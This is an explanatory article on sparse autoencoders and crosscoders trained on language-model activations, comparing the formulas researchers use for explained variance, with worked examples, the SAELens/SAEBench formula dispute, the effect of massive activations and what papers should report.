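# Explained variance as a measure of sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

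## Sparse autoencoders and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the vector of numbers, called activations, that the language model produces at one layer for one piece of text and reconstructs it as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. A crosscoder does the same for several layers, or several models, at once. The reconstruction is never exact, and explained variance is the usual single-number summary of how close it comes. It is the share of the activations' variation around their average that the reconstructions reproduce, where 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

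### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, a transformer (the architecture behind current chat assistants) carries a long vector from layer to layer, 768 numbers in the case of GPT-2 Small. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the outputs of the two blocks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they most often attach SAEs to it in the middle layers. From here on, an activation means the whole vector at one layer for one token.

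The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual axes, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one of them. SAE research starts from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a feature (a property that the network itself represents) corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap a little. If only a few features are present on any one token, the overlap does limited harm, and a method that looks for sparse sums may be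 able to separate the features.

Neither hypothesis is established. Barez and colleagues list representations that do not fit the linear hypothesis, and note that neurons can respond to several concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Anyone who trains an SAE relies on both hypotheses holding well enough at the layer in question.

### From activation to reconstruction

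Call the activation x and let it have d numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E and adds a bias vector b:

a = Ex + b

The result has m numbers, one for each latent, and m is much larger than d. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used four times as many latents as dimensions. At the far end, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. A nonlinear function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero, which leaves the sparse code z:

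z = σ(a)

The decoder turns the code back into a vector of the original size, with a second matrix D and a second bias c:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction for one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore c plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by that latent's value in z. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) calls the columns together a dictionary of directions.

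For example, suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and an SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and all biases are zero. For the activation (3, 4.2), this gives 3, 4.2 and 5.16. If the nonlinearity keeps only the largest of these, the code is (0, 0, 5.16), and the decoder returns 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13). The squared distance between the activation and this reconstruction is about 0.014, while the squared length of the activation is 26.64, so one active latent is enough to reconstruct both coordinates with little error.

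Training adjusts E, D and the biases over a large sample of activations so as to make a loss small. In its general form the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S measures how far the code is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of that second term. (Some designs add a further term to keep latents in use.) Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why reconstruction alone will not do: without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could learn to copy its input without separating anything. The two aims pull against each other. For a given dictionary size and training method, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction.

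The common designs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- An L1-penalised ReLU SAE sets negative entries of a to zero and adds the sum of the remaining entries to the loss, which drives small values to zero but also shrinks the large ones that the reconstruction needs.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n tokens, so that one token can use more than k latents and another fewer.
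- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets everything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents itself.

L0 is the number of active latents per token, averaged over tokens. TopK fixes the number for every token, and BatchTopK fixes its average over a training batch. (Outside training, BatchTopK instead applies a single threshold estimated from earlier batches, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.) With the other two designs, the experimenter sets λ and can measure L0 only afterwards. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) shows how hard it is to predict L0 from λ. Its JumpReLU SAEs with about 16, 32 and 64 active latents used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. The paper also reports, as a problem with earlier studies, that they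 compared SAEs of clearly different sparsity because their searches had found no closer match.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE whose single set of latents reconstructs several activations at once. To encode one token's activations x₁, x₂, … at several layers, the crosscoder multiplies each by that layer's own encoder matrix and adds up the results before the nonlinearity: z = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b). Each layer also has its own decoder, so that x̂₁ = D₁z + c₁, x̂₂ = D₂z + c₂, and so on. One latent can therefore follow a feature that persists or changes from layer to layer. The loss is the sum of the layers' squared errors plus a sparsity penalty, which in the original form multiplies each latent's value by the summed lengths of its decoder directions. The activations may also come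 from different models. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, with an ordinary dense one, and reported that their crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the method to successive snapshots of one model during training.

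### What researchers measure

Reconstruction error, or MSE, is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over tokens. It depends on the scale of the activations, so multiplying every activation and reconstruction by ten makes the MSE a hundred times larger, although the fit is no better or worse. Gao and colleagues therefore divide the MSE by the MSE of always predicting the mean activation. Subtracting this normalised MSE from one gives explained variance. Papers usually report MSE or its normalised form together with L0, because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse.

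Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model instead of the distance between vectors. The experimenter runs the model with x̂ in place of x and records its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, place this loss on a scale between two others, the loss of the untouched model and the loss after replacing the activation with zeros:

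loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the original loss, H\* the loss with reconstructions and H₀ the loss with zeros. If H is 3.0, H\* is 3.2 and H₀ is 12, the score is 8.8 / 9, or about 98%. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

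A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues suggest using a firing rate instead, for example below 0.01% of tokens, so counts from different papers may differ. Dead latents take up room in the dictionary but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining error.

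All these scores compare an SAE with its own input, with the language model's predictions, or with its own budget of latents. None compares the latents with the features the language model uses, because nobody has a list of those features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives this as the reason the field relies on proxy metrics. To test such metrics against known features, Chanin had to construct artificial activations from a dictionary fixed in advance. Reconstruction scores have the practical advantage of needing no labelled concepts. In Chanin's tests on a real language model, MSE also separated different SAEs more cleanly and steadily over the course of training than any other quality metric.

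Sparsity and reconstruction are proxies, and an SAE can do well on both without revealing any structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an SAE of unlimited width with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a direction for each. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly treat a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

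### Massive activations and outlier tokens

Token vectors in language models vary widely in size, so an average over tokens can be a poor summary. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a very few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They called these entries massive activations, using "activation" for a single number within the vector. They loosely define a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a middle layer, and at most four of them meet this definition. The largest is around 2,000, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

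These values appear in predictable places. In LLaMA2-7B, they occupy two fixed dimensions of the vector and appear only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they appear only on the starting token. In other models, including Mixtral-8x7B, they also appear on other punctuation marks and on words with little content, such as "and" or "of". They typically emerge within a few layers of the input, stay nearly constant through the middle layers, where most SAEs are trained, and fade in the last layers.

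Models depend on massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set four of them in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's ability to predict text collapsed, but setting them to their averages over many inputs hardly changed performance. Massive activations therefore work like a constant that the network needs but that carries almost no information about the particular text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward (MLP) block. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and cause numerical failures.

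An outlier token is a token whose activation has a norm, or length, far above the typical one, often because of massive activations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) finds that such tokens have norms ten to a hundred times those of other tokens, and that the first token of a text is always one of them. It classifies a token as an outlier if its squared norm exceeds 20 times the layer's median squared norm. This rule picks out at most 0.4% of tokens in four of the five models the paper examines. The exact threshold hardly matters because the gap between outliers and other tokens is so wide.

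A large activation can be easy to encode. Bussmann and colleagues plotted how many latents each token activated in a BatchTopK SAE. Some tokens activated one latent and others more than 80, and the marker that opens each sequence was at the low end. They take this as a sign that the marker's activation contains little information, which fits the finding that massive activations barely change from one input to the next.

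Squaring makes the imbalance much worse. Suppose 999 tokens have activations of norm 1 and one token has norm 50. The squared norms add up to 999 + 2,500, and the one token supplies 71% of the total. Reconstruction error and variance are both averages of squared lengths, so a few tokens can dominate either of them in the same way. Delisle and Tan found middle layers in which massive activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. The SAEs in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reconstructed the outlier tokens poorly, and without the exclusion rule these tokens, fewer than one in a thousand, would have dominated the squared error.

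## How explained variance is computed, and why versions differ

Explained variance compares two totals: the squared distance between the activations and their reconstructions, and the squared distance between the activations and their average. Researchers differ on whether to divide the totals or the individual terms, which average to subtract, and whether to subtract one at all. In the small example below, the same reconstructions score 0.45 by one formula in use and 0.99 by another.

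### The pooled formula

Over N tokens, an SAE's total squared error is Σ‖x − x̂‖². Nobody can tell from this number alone whether the fit is good, so it needs a baseline. The usual baseline is the best guess that ignores the token, which means predicting one fixed vector v for every activation. If μ is the mean of the N activations, the total error of such a guess is

Σ‖x − v‖² = Σ‖x − μ‖² + N‖μ − v‖²

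The cross term disappears because the differences x − μ add up to zero. The last term is zero when v equals μ and positive otherwise, so the mean is the best fixed guess, with a total error of Σ‖x − μ‖². Dividing this error by N gives the variance of the activations, which equals the sum of the variances of their d coordinates.

The pooled explained variance is

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). "Pooled" means that both sums run over all the tokens before the division. In regression, explained variance computed this way is called R².

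Suppose four tokens have the two-coordinate activations (3, 1), (−3, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an SAE reproduces the first coordinate perfectly but always returns zero for the second. Its reconstructions are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Each is a distance of 1 from the original activation, so the total squared error is 4. The mean activation is (0, 0), and the squared distances of the activations from it are 10, 10, 1 and 1, for a total of 22. The pooled explained variance is 1 − 4/22, or about 0.82.

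The score is 1 only if every reconstruction is exact, and it is 0 whenever the total error equals that of always predicting the mean. An SAE with no active latents returns its decoder bias c for every token, so it scores 0 if c equals the mean. An SAE with many active latents can also score 0 if its errors add up to the same total.

The score can be negative, and it has no lower limit because a reconstruction can be arbitrarily far from its target. If the SAE in the example returned (1, 0) for every token, its total error would be 22 + 4 = 26, and the score would be −0.18. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes the same case in terms of the FVU, which exceeds 1 whenever the reconstruction error is larger than the variance.

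Multiplying all activations by a constant or rotating the space does not change the pooled score, because scaling multiplies both sums by the same factor and rotation preserves distances. The code can either sum or average the squared errors over the d coordinates, as long as it does the same in the denominator. If it averages only the numerator, the FVU of a 768-dimensional activation is 768 times too small, and almost any SAE looks nearly perfect.

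A program can also compute the variance in one pass through the data, without storing all the activations until the mean is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a set of synthetic tests for SAEs, write the variance as the average squared norm minus the squared norm of the average, which requires only running sums. The sums need a number format with enough range and precision. In float16, which overflows at about 65,500, the square of any value of 256 or more is too large, and massive activations often exceed 256.

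### The same four tokens under five formulas

The table gives the pooled version and four alternatives. The first column of scores uses the example unchanged. The next column adds (10, 0) to every activation and every reconstruction, which keeps the errors the same but moves the mean away from zero. The last column adds (0.5, 0) to the reconstructions only.

| Version | Formula | Original | Everything shifted by (10, 0) | Reconstructions shifted by (0.5, 0) |
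|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖² | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Per-token | 1 − average over tokens of ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖² | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Per-dimension | 1 − average over coordinates j of Σ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² / Σ(xⱼ − μⱼ)² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Uncentred | 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖² | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Residual-variance | 1 − Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

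### Dividing before averaging

The per-token version computes the ratio of squared error to squared distance from the mean for each token, then averages the ratios. In the example, the ratios are 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.55, so the score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

The per-token and pooled versions use the same errors and differ only in how they weight tokens. If r is a token's ratio and s is its squared distance from the mean, the pooled FVU is Σsr / Σs, an average of the ratios weighted by s. The two outlier tokens, which are far from the mean, therefore have 20/22 (91%) of the weight in the pooled version, but only half in the per-token version, which weights all tokens equally. The two scores agree when r and s are uncorrelated, for example when all activations are equally far from the mean.

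Tokens close to the mean can distort the per-token score, because the denominator of their ratio is nearly zero. Suppose 99 tokens have a ratio of 0.1, and the hundredth is 0.1 from the mean and has a reconstruction error of 0.5. Its ratio is 0.25/0.01, or 25. That one token lowers the per-token score from 0.90 to 0.65, although its error may be smaller than every other token's.

The per-dimension version calculates one ratio for each coordinate and averages them equally. In the example, the SAE makes no error on the first coordinate, whose squared deviations add up to 18, and leaves all 4 units unexplained on the second. The ratios are therefore 0 and 1, which average to 0.50. Weighting the coordinates by their variances instead would give the pooled result, (18 × 0 + 4 × 1)/22. The pooled FVU is a variance-weighted average over coordinates, and the same holds for any full set of perpendicular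 directions. Delisle and Tan use this property to calculate one FVU for the direction with the most variance and another for everything else.

An equal-weighted average over coordinates depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes of the example by 45 degrees makes the squared deviations along them 17 and 5, with 2 units of error on each. The per-dimension score rises from 0.50 to 0.74 even though the SAE has not changed, while the pooled score stays at 0.82. We have little reason to want a score that depends on the individual axes of the residual stream, since they have no special role.

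### Which mean to subtract

The uncentred version leaves out the mean and divides by Σ‖x‖². Setting v to zero in the identity above shows what this does:

Σ‖x‖² = Σ‖x − μ‖² + N‖μ‖²

The baseline is now a guess of zero for every token, so reproducing the mean raises the SAE's score, even though a single constant vector can do that. In the original example the mean is already zero, so the score stays the same. After the shift by (10, 0), the denominator is 22 + 4 × 100 = 422 and the score rises to 1 − 4/422, or about 0.99, although the SAE still captures none of the variation in the second coordinate.

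How much subtracting the mean changes the score for real activations depends on how far their mean is from zero. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, forgot to subtract it in a 2025 experiment and published the scores from before and after the correction. The experiment replaced the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with the nearest of 4,096 cluster centres. The correction lowered the score from 0.889 to 0.857 at layer 3 and from 0.804 to 0.720 at layer 4.

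Both FVUs in each of these pairs have the same error in the numerator, so dividing the uncentred FVU by the pooled one gives the variance as a share of the average squared norm. This share is 0.111/0.143, or about 78%, at layer 3 and about 70% at layer 4. The mean vector accounts for the remaining 22% and 30%. Heimersheim's runs with 16,384 clusters give the same shares, as expected, because the shares depend on the activations and not on the reconstruction method. Knowing a layer's variance share is therefore enough to convert an uncentred score for that layer into a pooled one.

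An uncentred score is hard to interpret without knowing the mean's share of the squared norm. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* uses the uncentred formula, calling the result explained variance "as is customary" but explaining that it is really a fraction of the squared norm. Its SAEs score above 0.7 at every layer of the five models tested. If the mean accounted for a quarter of the squared norm at some layer, an uncentred score of 0.70 there would correspond to a pooled score of 1 − 0.30/0.75, or 0.60.

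Programs that do subtract a mean may take it from the whole dataset or from each batch separately. For a batch of n tokens with its own mean m,

Σ‖x − m‖² = Σ‖x − μ‖² − n‖m − μ‖²

so a batch mean can only make the denominator smaller and the score lower. The four tokens show how much the grouping can matter when batches are tiny. Pair (3, 1) with (0, 1), and (−3, −1) with (0, −1), and the squared deviations within each pair add up to 4.5, against an error of 2. Both batches score 0.56. Pair (3, 1) with (0, −1), and (−3, −1) with (0, 1), and both score 0.69. Pairing the two long activations with each other and the two short ones with each other gives batch scores of 0.90 and 0, which average to 0.45. In that last case the batch means are both zero, so the whole difference from 0.82 comes from dividing within each batch before averaging.

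Large batches reduce the problem. If tokens are drawn independently, the variance measured around the mean of a batch of n tokens is too low by a fraction 1/n on average, which is about 0.05% for 2,048 tokens. But tokens from the same text are not independent. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* finds that activations within a text share a common component, and that in deeper layers this component accounts for more of the correlation between distant tokens. The mean of a batch made up of a few long texts can therefore be far from the dataset mean. The simplest remedy is to compute one mean over all scored tokens and divide only once, at the end.

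### Ignoring a constant error

The residual-variance version replaces the squared error with the variance of the error. The two differ by the average error:

average of ‖x − x̂‖² = variance of (x − x̂) + ‖average of (x − x̂)‖²

The residual-variance score thus doesn't penalize an SAE for being wrong by the same vector on every token. Shifting the reconstructions in the example by (0.5, 0) raises each squared error from 1 to 1.25. The pooled score drops to 1 − 5/22, or 0.77, but the residual-variance score stays at 0.82 because the variance of the errors is unchanged.

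Lightning AI's *Explained Variance*, the manual page for that metric in the TorchMetrics library, gives an example with the targets 1, 1 and −6 and the predictions 2, 2 and −5. Every prediction is too high by 1, but the metric ignores constant errors and returns a perfect 1.0000. The pooled formula would give 0.91. By default, the library also averages the scores of several outputs with equal weight, so applying it to activations with the default settings gives a per-dimension score that ignores constant errors. An option weights the outputs by their variance instead. On the four tokens, the default gives 0.50 and the weighted option gives 0.82, with or without the shift of (0.5, 0).

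For a well-trained SAE, the choice between the pooled score and the residual-variance score should seldom matter. If the bias c appears only in the decoder, the squared error is smallest when the errors average to zero, because adjusting c can remove any constant error. The two scores are then equal on data like the training data. They can differ when the evaluation uses a different kind of text, a different selection of tokens, or a language model other than the one the SAE was trained on. In those cases a constant error is a real failure, so the pooled score, which counts it, is safer to report. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the failure a new bias would fix.

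### The dispute over SAELens and SAEBench

Much SAE research relies on shared code, so a formula in one library can end up in many papers. In 2025 Heimersheim reported that SAELens, an open-source library for training and evaluating SAEs, and SAEBench, the benchmark suite of Karvonen and colleagues, both used the per-token version. The discrepancy was discovered because a comparison between SAEs and clustering had used pooled scores for one method and per-token scores for the other.

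Heimersheim considered the pooled formula the sensible one and could not think of a natural quantity that corresponds to the per-token formula. Others in the discussion were unsure at first whether the code used the per-token formula, because it appeared to sum the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing, as the pooled formula requires. Heimersheim replied that these sums ran over the coordinates of each vector, not over the tokens. The code stored a ratio for each token and later averaged them.

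People also disagreed about what to call it. One participant thought it had to be a bug, since the result is not a fraction of the variance and the denominators can come very close to zero. Heimersheim's impression was that people regarded the formulas as alternative definitions to choose from. An average relative error per token is legitimate to measure, and someone who wants ordinary tokens to count as much as extreme ones might prefer it. But it is not what "explained variance" means, and a reader who knows R² from statistics will misread it.

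How much the choice of version matters depends on which SAEs are being compared. Heimersheim plotted the two versions against each other for a set of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and found them roughly proportional within each layer, but with a different ratio at each layer. We would expect this if the SAEs at a layer spread their errors over the tokens in similar patterns and differ mainly in the overall size of those errors. In the four-token example, the per-token FVU is 0.55 and the pooled FVU is 0.18, a ratio of about 3. An SAE that halved every squared error would halve both FVUs, so the ratio would still be 3. At a layer where all activations were equally far from their mean, the ratio would be 1.

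The two versions should therefore rank SAEs on one layer in much the same order, as long as every SAE in a ranking is scored with the same version. Comparing layers is riskier, because part of any difference in per-token scores may come from how the activations' distances from the mean vary at each layer. The evidence for proportionality also covers only two layers of one small model. Proportionality could fail for SAEs that distribute their errors differently, for example if one design did especially well on tokens far from the mean and another on tokens close to it.

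Heimersheim contacted the developers of SAEBench about replacing the calculation or offering both versions, and SAELens would probably follow. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later built as an extension of SAELens, uses the pooled form, with whole-dataset sums and a centred variance. The SAEBench package page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, still offers a frozen branch of the code that reproduces the original paper's results. A report of a SAEBench score therefore needs to include the code version to identify the formula.

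### Definitions in papers from 2026

The discussion did not settle on one definition for the field. Two papers cite the same source for the metric, a 2025 paper by Zaigrajew and colleagues, but give different formulas. Both apply SAEs to embeddings, which are vectors that represent a whole sentence or image rather than one token. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the pooled version. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) says in a footnote that it divides the variance of the error by the variance of the input for each datapoint, then averages over datapoints.

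Taken literally, the variance of a single datapoint can only mean the spread of its own coordinates around their average, which gives yet another formula. For the activation (3, 1), the coordinates average 2 and have a variance of 1, while the error (0, 1) has a variance of 0.25, so the ratio is 0.25. The four ratios in the example are 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 0.38. The gap between the per-datapoint and pooled scores is probably smaller in practice. The paper centres and normalises its embeddings first, and if this gives every embedding the same length, datapoints have nearly equal weight in the pooled version too. However, readers have to infer this from the description of the preprocessing.

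The residual-variance version is also in current use, under different names. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it as "explained variance", alongside an MSE that does count constant errors. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) calls the same formula the "fraction of variance explained" and specifies that each variance is computed over all scored tokens for one dimension. Both papers sum the variances over dimensions before dividing, which avoids the equal weighting that TorchMetrics applies by default. Their scores should therefore be close to pooled scores for SAEs without a constant error. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* also uses the label "explained variance", but its formula is uncentred, so its scores may not be close to pooled scores even for those SAEs.

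### What a paper has to report

The name of the metric settles very little, then, and a reader who wants to reproduce a score needs several other facts:

- **The formula in symbols.** It should show what the sums run over and where the division takes place. A formula with Var in it should say whether the variance is over tokens or over coordinates.
- **The source of the mean.** It may come from the training data, from the scored tokens or from each batch. If the code scores batches separately, the paper should give the batch size and say how it combines the results.
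- **The tokens.** This includes the dataset, the number of tokens, the length of the texts and any exclusions. Heimersheim, for instance, used texts of 128 tokens from the OpenWebText collection to match SAEBench. Luo and colleagues removed the position that marks the beginning of each sequence from their training activations. A paper that does this should also say whether such positions count in the score.
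- **The preprocessing.** Multiplying all activations by one number has no effect on any of the formulas above. Rescaling each activation to the same length does, because it changes how much each token counts.
- **The state of the SAE during scoring.** For a BatchTopK SAE, the paper should say whether the batch rule or the fixed threshold selected the latents. The L0 should come from the same run as the score.
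- **The version of the code,** where the calculation comes from a library.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) comes close to this standard. Its eight training runs all share the same mean and scale. It measures the FVU on 65,536 activations at each checkpoint and, after training, on a separate sample of 1,048,576. On the larger sample, the FVU is about 0.113 at layer 3, where the runs differ by at most 0.0003, and about 0.155 at layer 4, where they differ by at most 0.0016. In Heimersheim's experiment, forgetting to subtract the mean changed the score by 0.03 at one layer and 0.08 at the other. The number can therefore be very stable under a fixed procedure, and a difference between two papers may come entirely from the formula even when it is many times larger than the spread between runs.

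Authors can also make conversion possible by publishing four quantities alongside the score: the average squared error, the average squared norm of the activations, the norm of their mean, and the norm of the average error. These are enough to calculate the pooled, uncentred and residual-variance versions. The per-token version requires the ratio for each token, which can't be calculated from totals.

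## What explained variance adds to reconstruction error and L0

On one fixed set of activations, pooled explained variance is the reconstruction error on a different scale. If V is the variance of the activations, then

explained variance = 1 − MSE / V

V does not depend on the SAE, so the SAE with the lower MSE always has the higher explained variance, and halving the MSE halves the FVU. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports raw MSEs of 3.11, 2.63 and 2.35 for TopK SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Judging whether 3.11 is a good fit requires V, but the largest SAE leaves 24% less variance unexplained than the smallest, whatever V is.

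Explained variance also has the weaknesses of squared error. A few tokens with very large activation norms can dominate both scores. Both also weight an error equally whether or not the language model uses the direction in which the error lies.

### A zero point and freedom from units

Explained variance adds a baseline that MSE lacks, since it is zero when the SAE's error equals that of always predicting the mean activation. It also has no units, because multiplying the activations by c multiplies both the MSE and the variance by c², leaving their ratio unchanged. Suppose one SAE has an MSE of 5 on activations with a variance of 10, and another has an MSE of 50 on activations with a variance of 1,000. The second SAE's MSE is ten times larger, but it explains 95% of the variance, while the first explains only 50%.

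*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main measure of reconstruction because the vision model's activations were centred but not rescaled, so the raw error depended on their scale. The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance on test images.

Raw MSEs are also hard to compare because many programs average the squared error over the coordinates of the activation instead of summing it. Suppose two SAEs both have an average squared distance of 384 per token, but one is trained on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and the other on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512. A program that averages over coordinates reports 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second, while a program that sums reports 384 for both. Explained variance is the same in either program, as long as each one averages or sums the variance as it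 does the squared error.

Rescaling the activations and their reconstructions together doesn't change explained variance, but training on rescaled activations can produce a different SAE. In an L1-penalised SAE with decoder directions of fixed length, multiplying the activations by c > 1 multiplies the squared error by c² but the penalty only by c. With the same coefficient λ, the penalty then has less weight relative to the error, so the trained SAE will generally have a different L0 and explained variance.

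### Comparing layers and models

Researchers often use explained variance to compare layers whose activations differ in size. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16 active latents on ten layers of a transformer for medical records. On two datasets, explained variance was close to 1 at the input, fell to its lowest at layer 6 and partly recovered towards the output. According to the paper, the representations at layer 6 are the hardest to reconstruct sparsely, which is consistent with their being distributed and far from the identity of individual tokens.

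The SAEs did reproduce a smaller share of the variance at layer 6. The reason is harder to establish, because dividing by V corrects for the amount of variance but not for what it consists of. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in Pythia-160M lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. The share was 5% in the token embeddings, 93% at layer 4 and 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it was about 4–5% throughout.

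An SAE that reproduced PC1 perfectly at every layer and always left 30% of the remaining variance unexplained would have an explained variance of 0.72 on the embeddings, 0.98 at layer 4 and 0.84 at layer 10. The layers would look very different in a plot of these scores, even though the SAE reconstructed everything outside PC1 equally well at each of them.

Published SAEs show a similar effect. Delisle and Tan scored two SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 62. The SAE at layer 13 explained 88% of the variance, and the one at layer 22 explained 80%. Both scored 73% when PC1 was removed from the error and the variance, so PC1 accounted for the whole difference. The corresponding SAE at layer 7 scored 94% overall and 87% without PC1, higher than the other two on both measures.

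Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. An SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B with 21.5 active latents explained 83% of the variance, and one on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B with 32 active latents explained 63%. Without PC1, the scores were 64% and 62%.

Removing one direction does not make the remaining variance comparable across layers. At an early layer, much of it may reflect which token the model has just read, and an SAE with enough latents can store a direction for each common token. Later layers may hold more information about the context, which takes many more forms. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that explained variance stayed high across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, but that putting the reconstructions into the model preserved much less of its performance at layers 2 to 4 than at the first two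 layers or the deeper ones. Two layers with similar explained variance can therefore differ in how well their reconstructions preserve the model's performance.

### Why the score needs L0

An SAE can reach an explained variance of exactly 1 without finding any features beyond the original neurons. For activations with 768 dimensions, it can do this with 1,536 latents, two for each coordinate. One latent copies the coordinate when it is positive, the other copies its magnitude when it is negative, and the decoder restores the sign. The reconstruction is perfect, but up to 768 latents are active on each token.

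Real comparisons need the same caution. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares several designs at a target L0 of about 380. The highest explained variance, 0.991, came from a design that sets its own L0 and activated 1,184 latents on average, so the paper leaves it out of the ranking. Among the designs matched to the target, JumpReLU scored highest with 0.986, against 0.973 for BatchTopK. Scores this close to 1 are easier to compare by FVU, which was about half as large for JumpReLU (0.014 against 0.027). The matching is imperfect, because the standard SAE had only 346 active latents. A small part of its deficit, with a score of 0.899, may come from this lower L0.

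### Drawing and reading the curves

A sparsity–reconstruction curve shows the trade-off over a range of L0 values. Researchers train several SAEs of the same design with different values of k or λ, score them on the same tokens, and plot L0 on one axis and MSE, FVU or explained variance on the other. Each design gets its own curve.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, connect these curves to rate–distortion theory, which studies how much information a message must contain to achieve a given accuracy. They treat L0 as the rate and MSE as the distortion. For a permitted error D₀, the frontier is

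R\*(D₀) = the lowest L0 of any SAE whose MSE is at most D₀

A plotted curve approximates this frontier, because it contains only the SAEs that somebody trained. A design trained with a badly chosen learning rate will look worse than it would with a better one.

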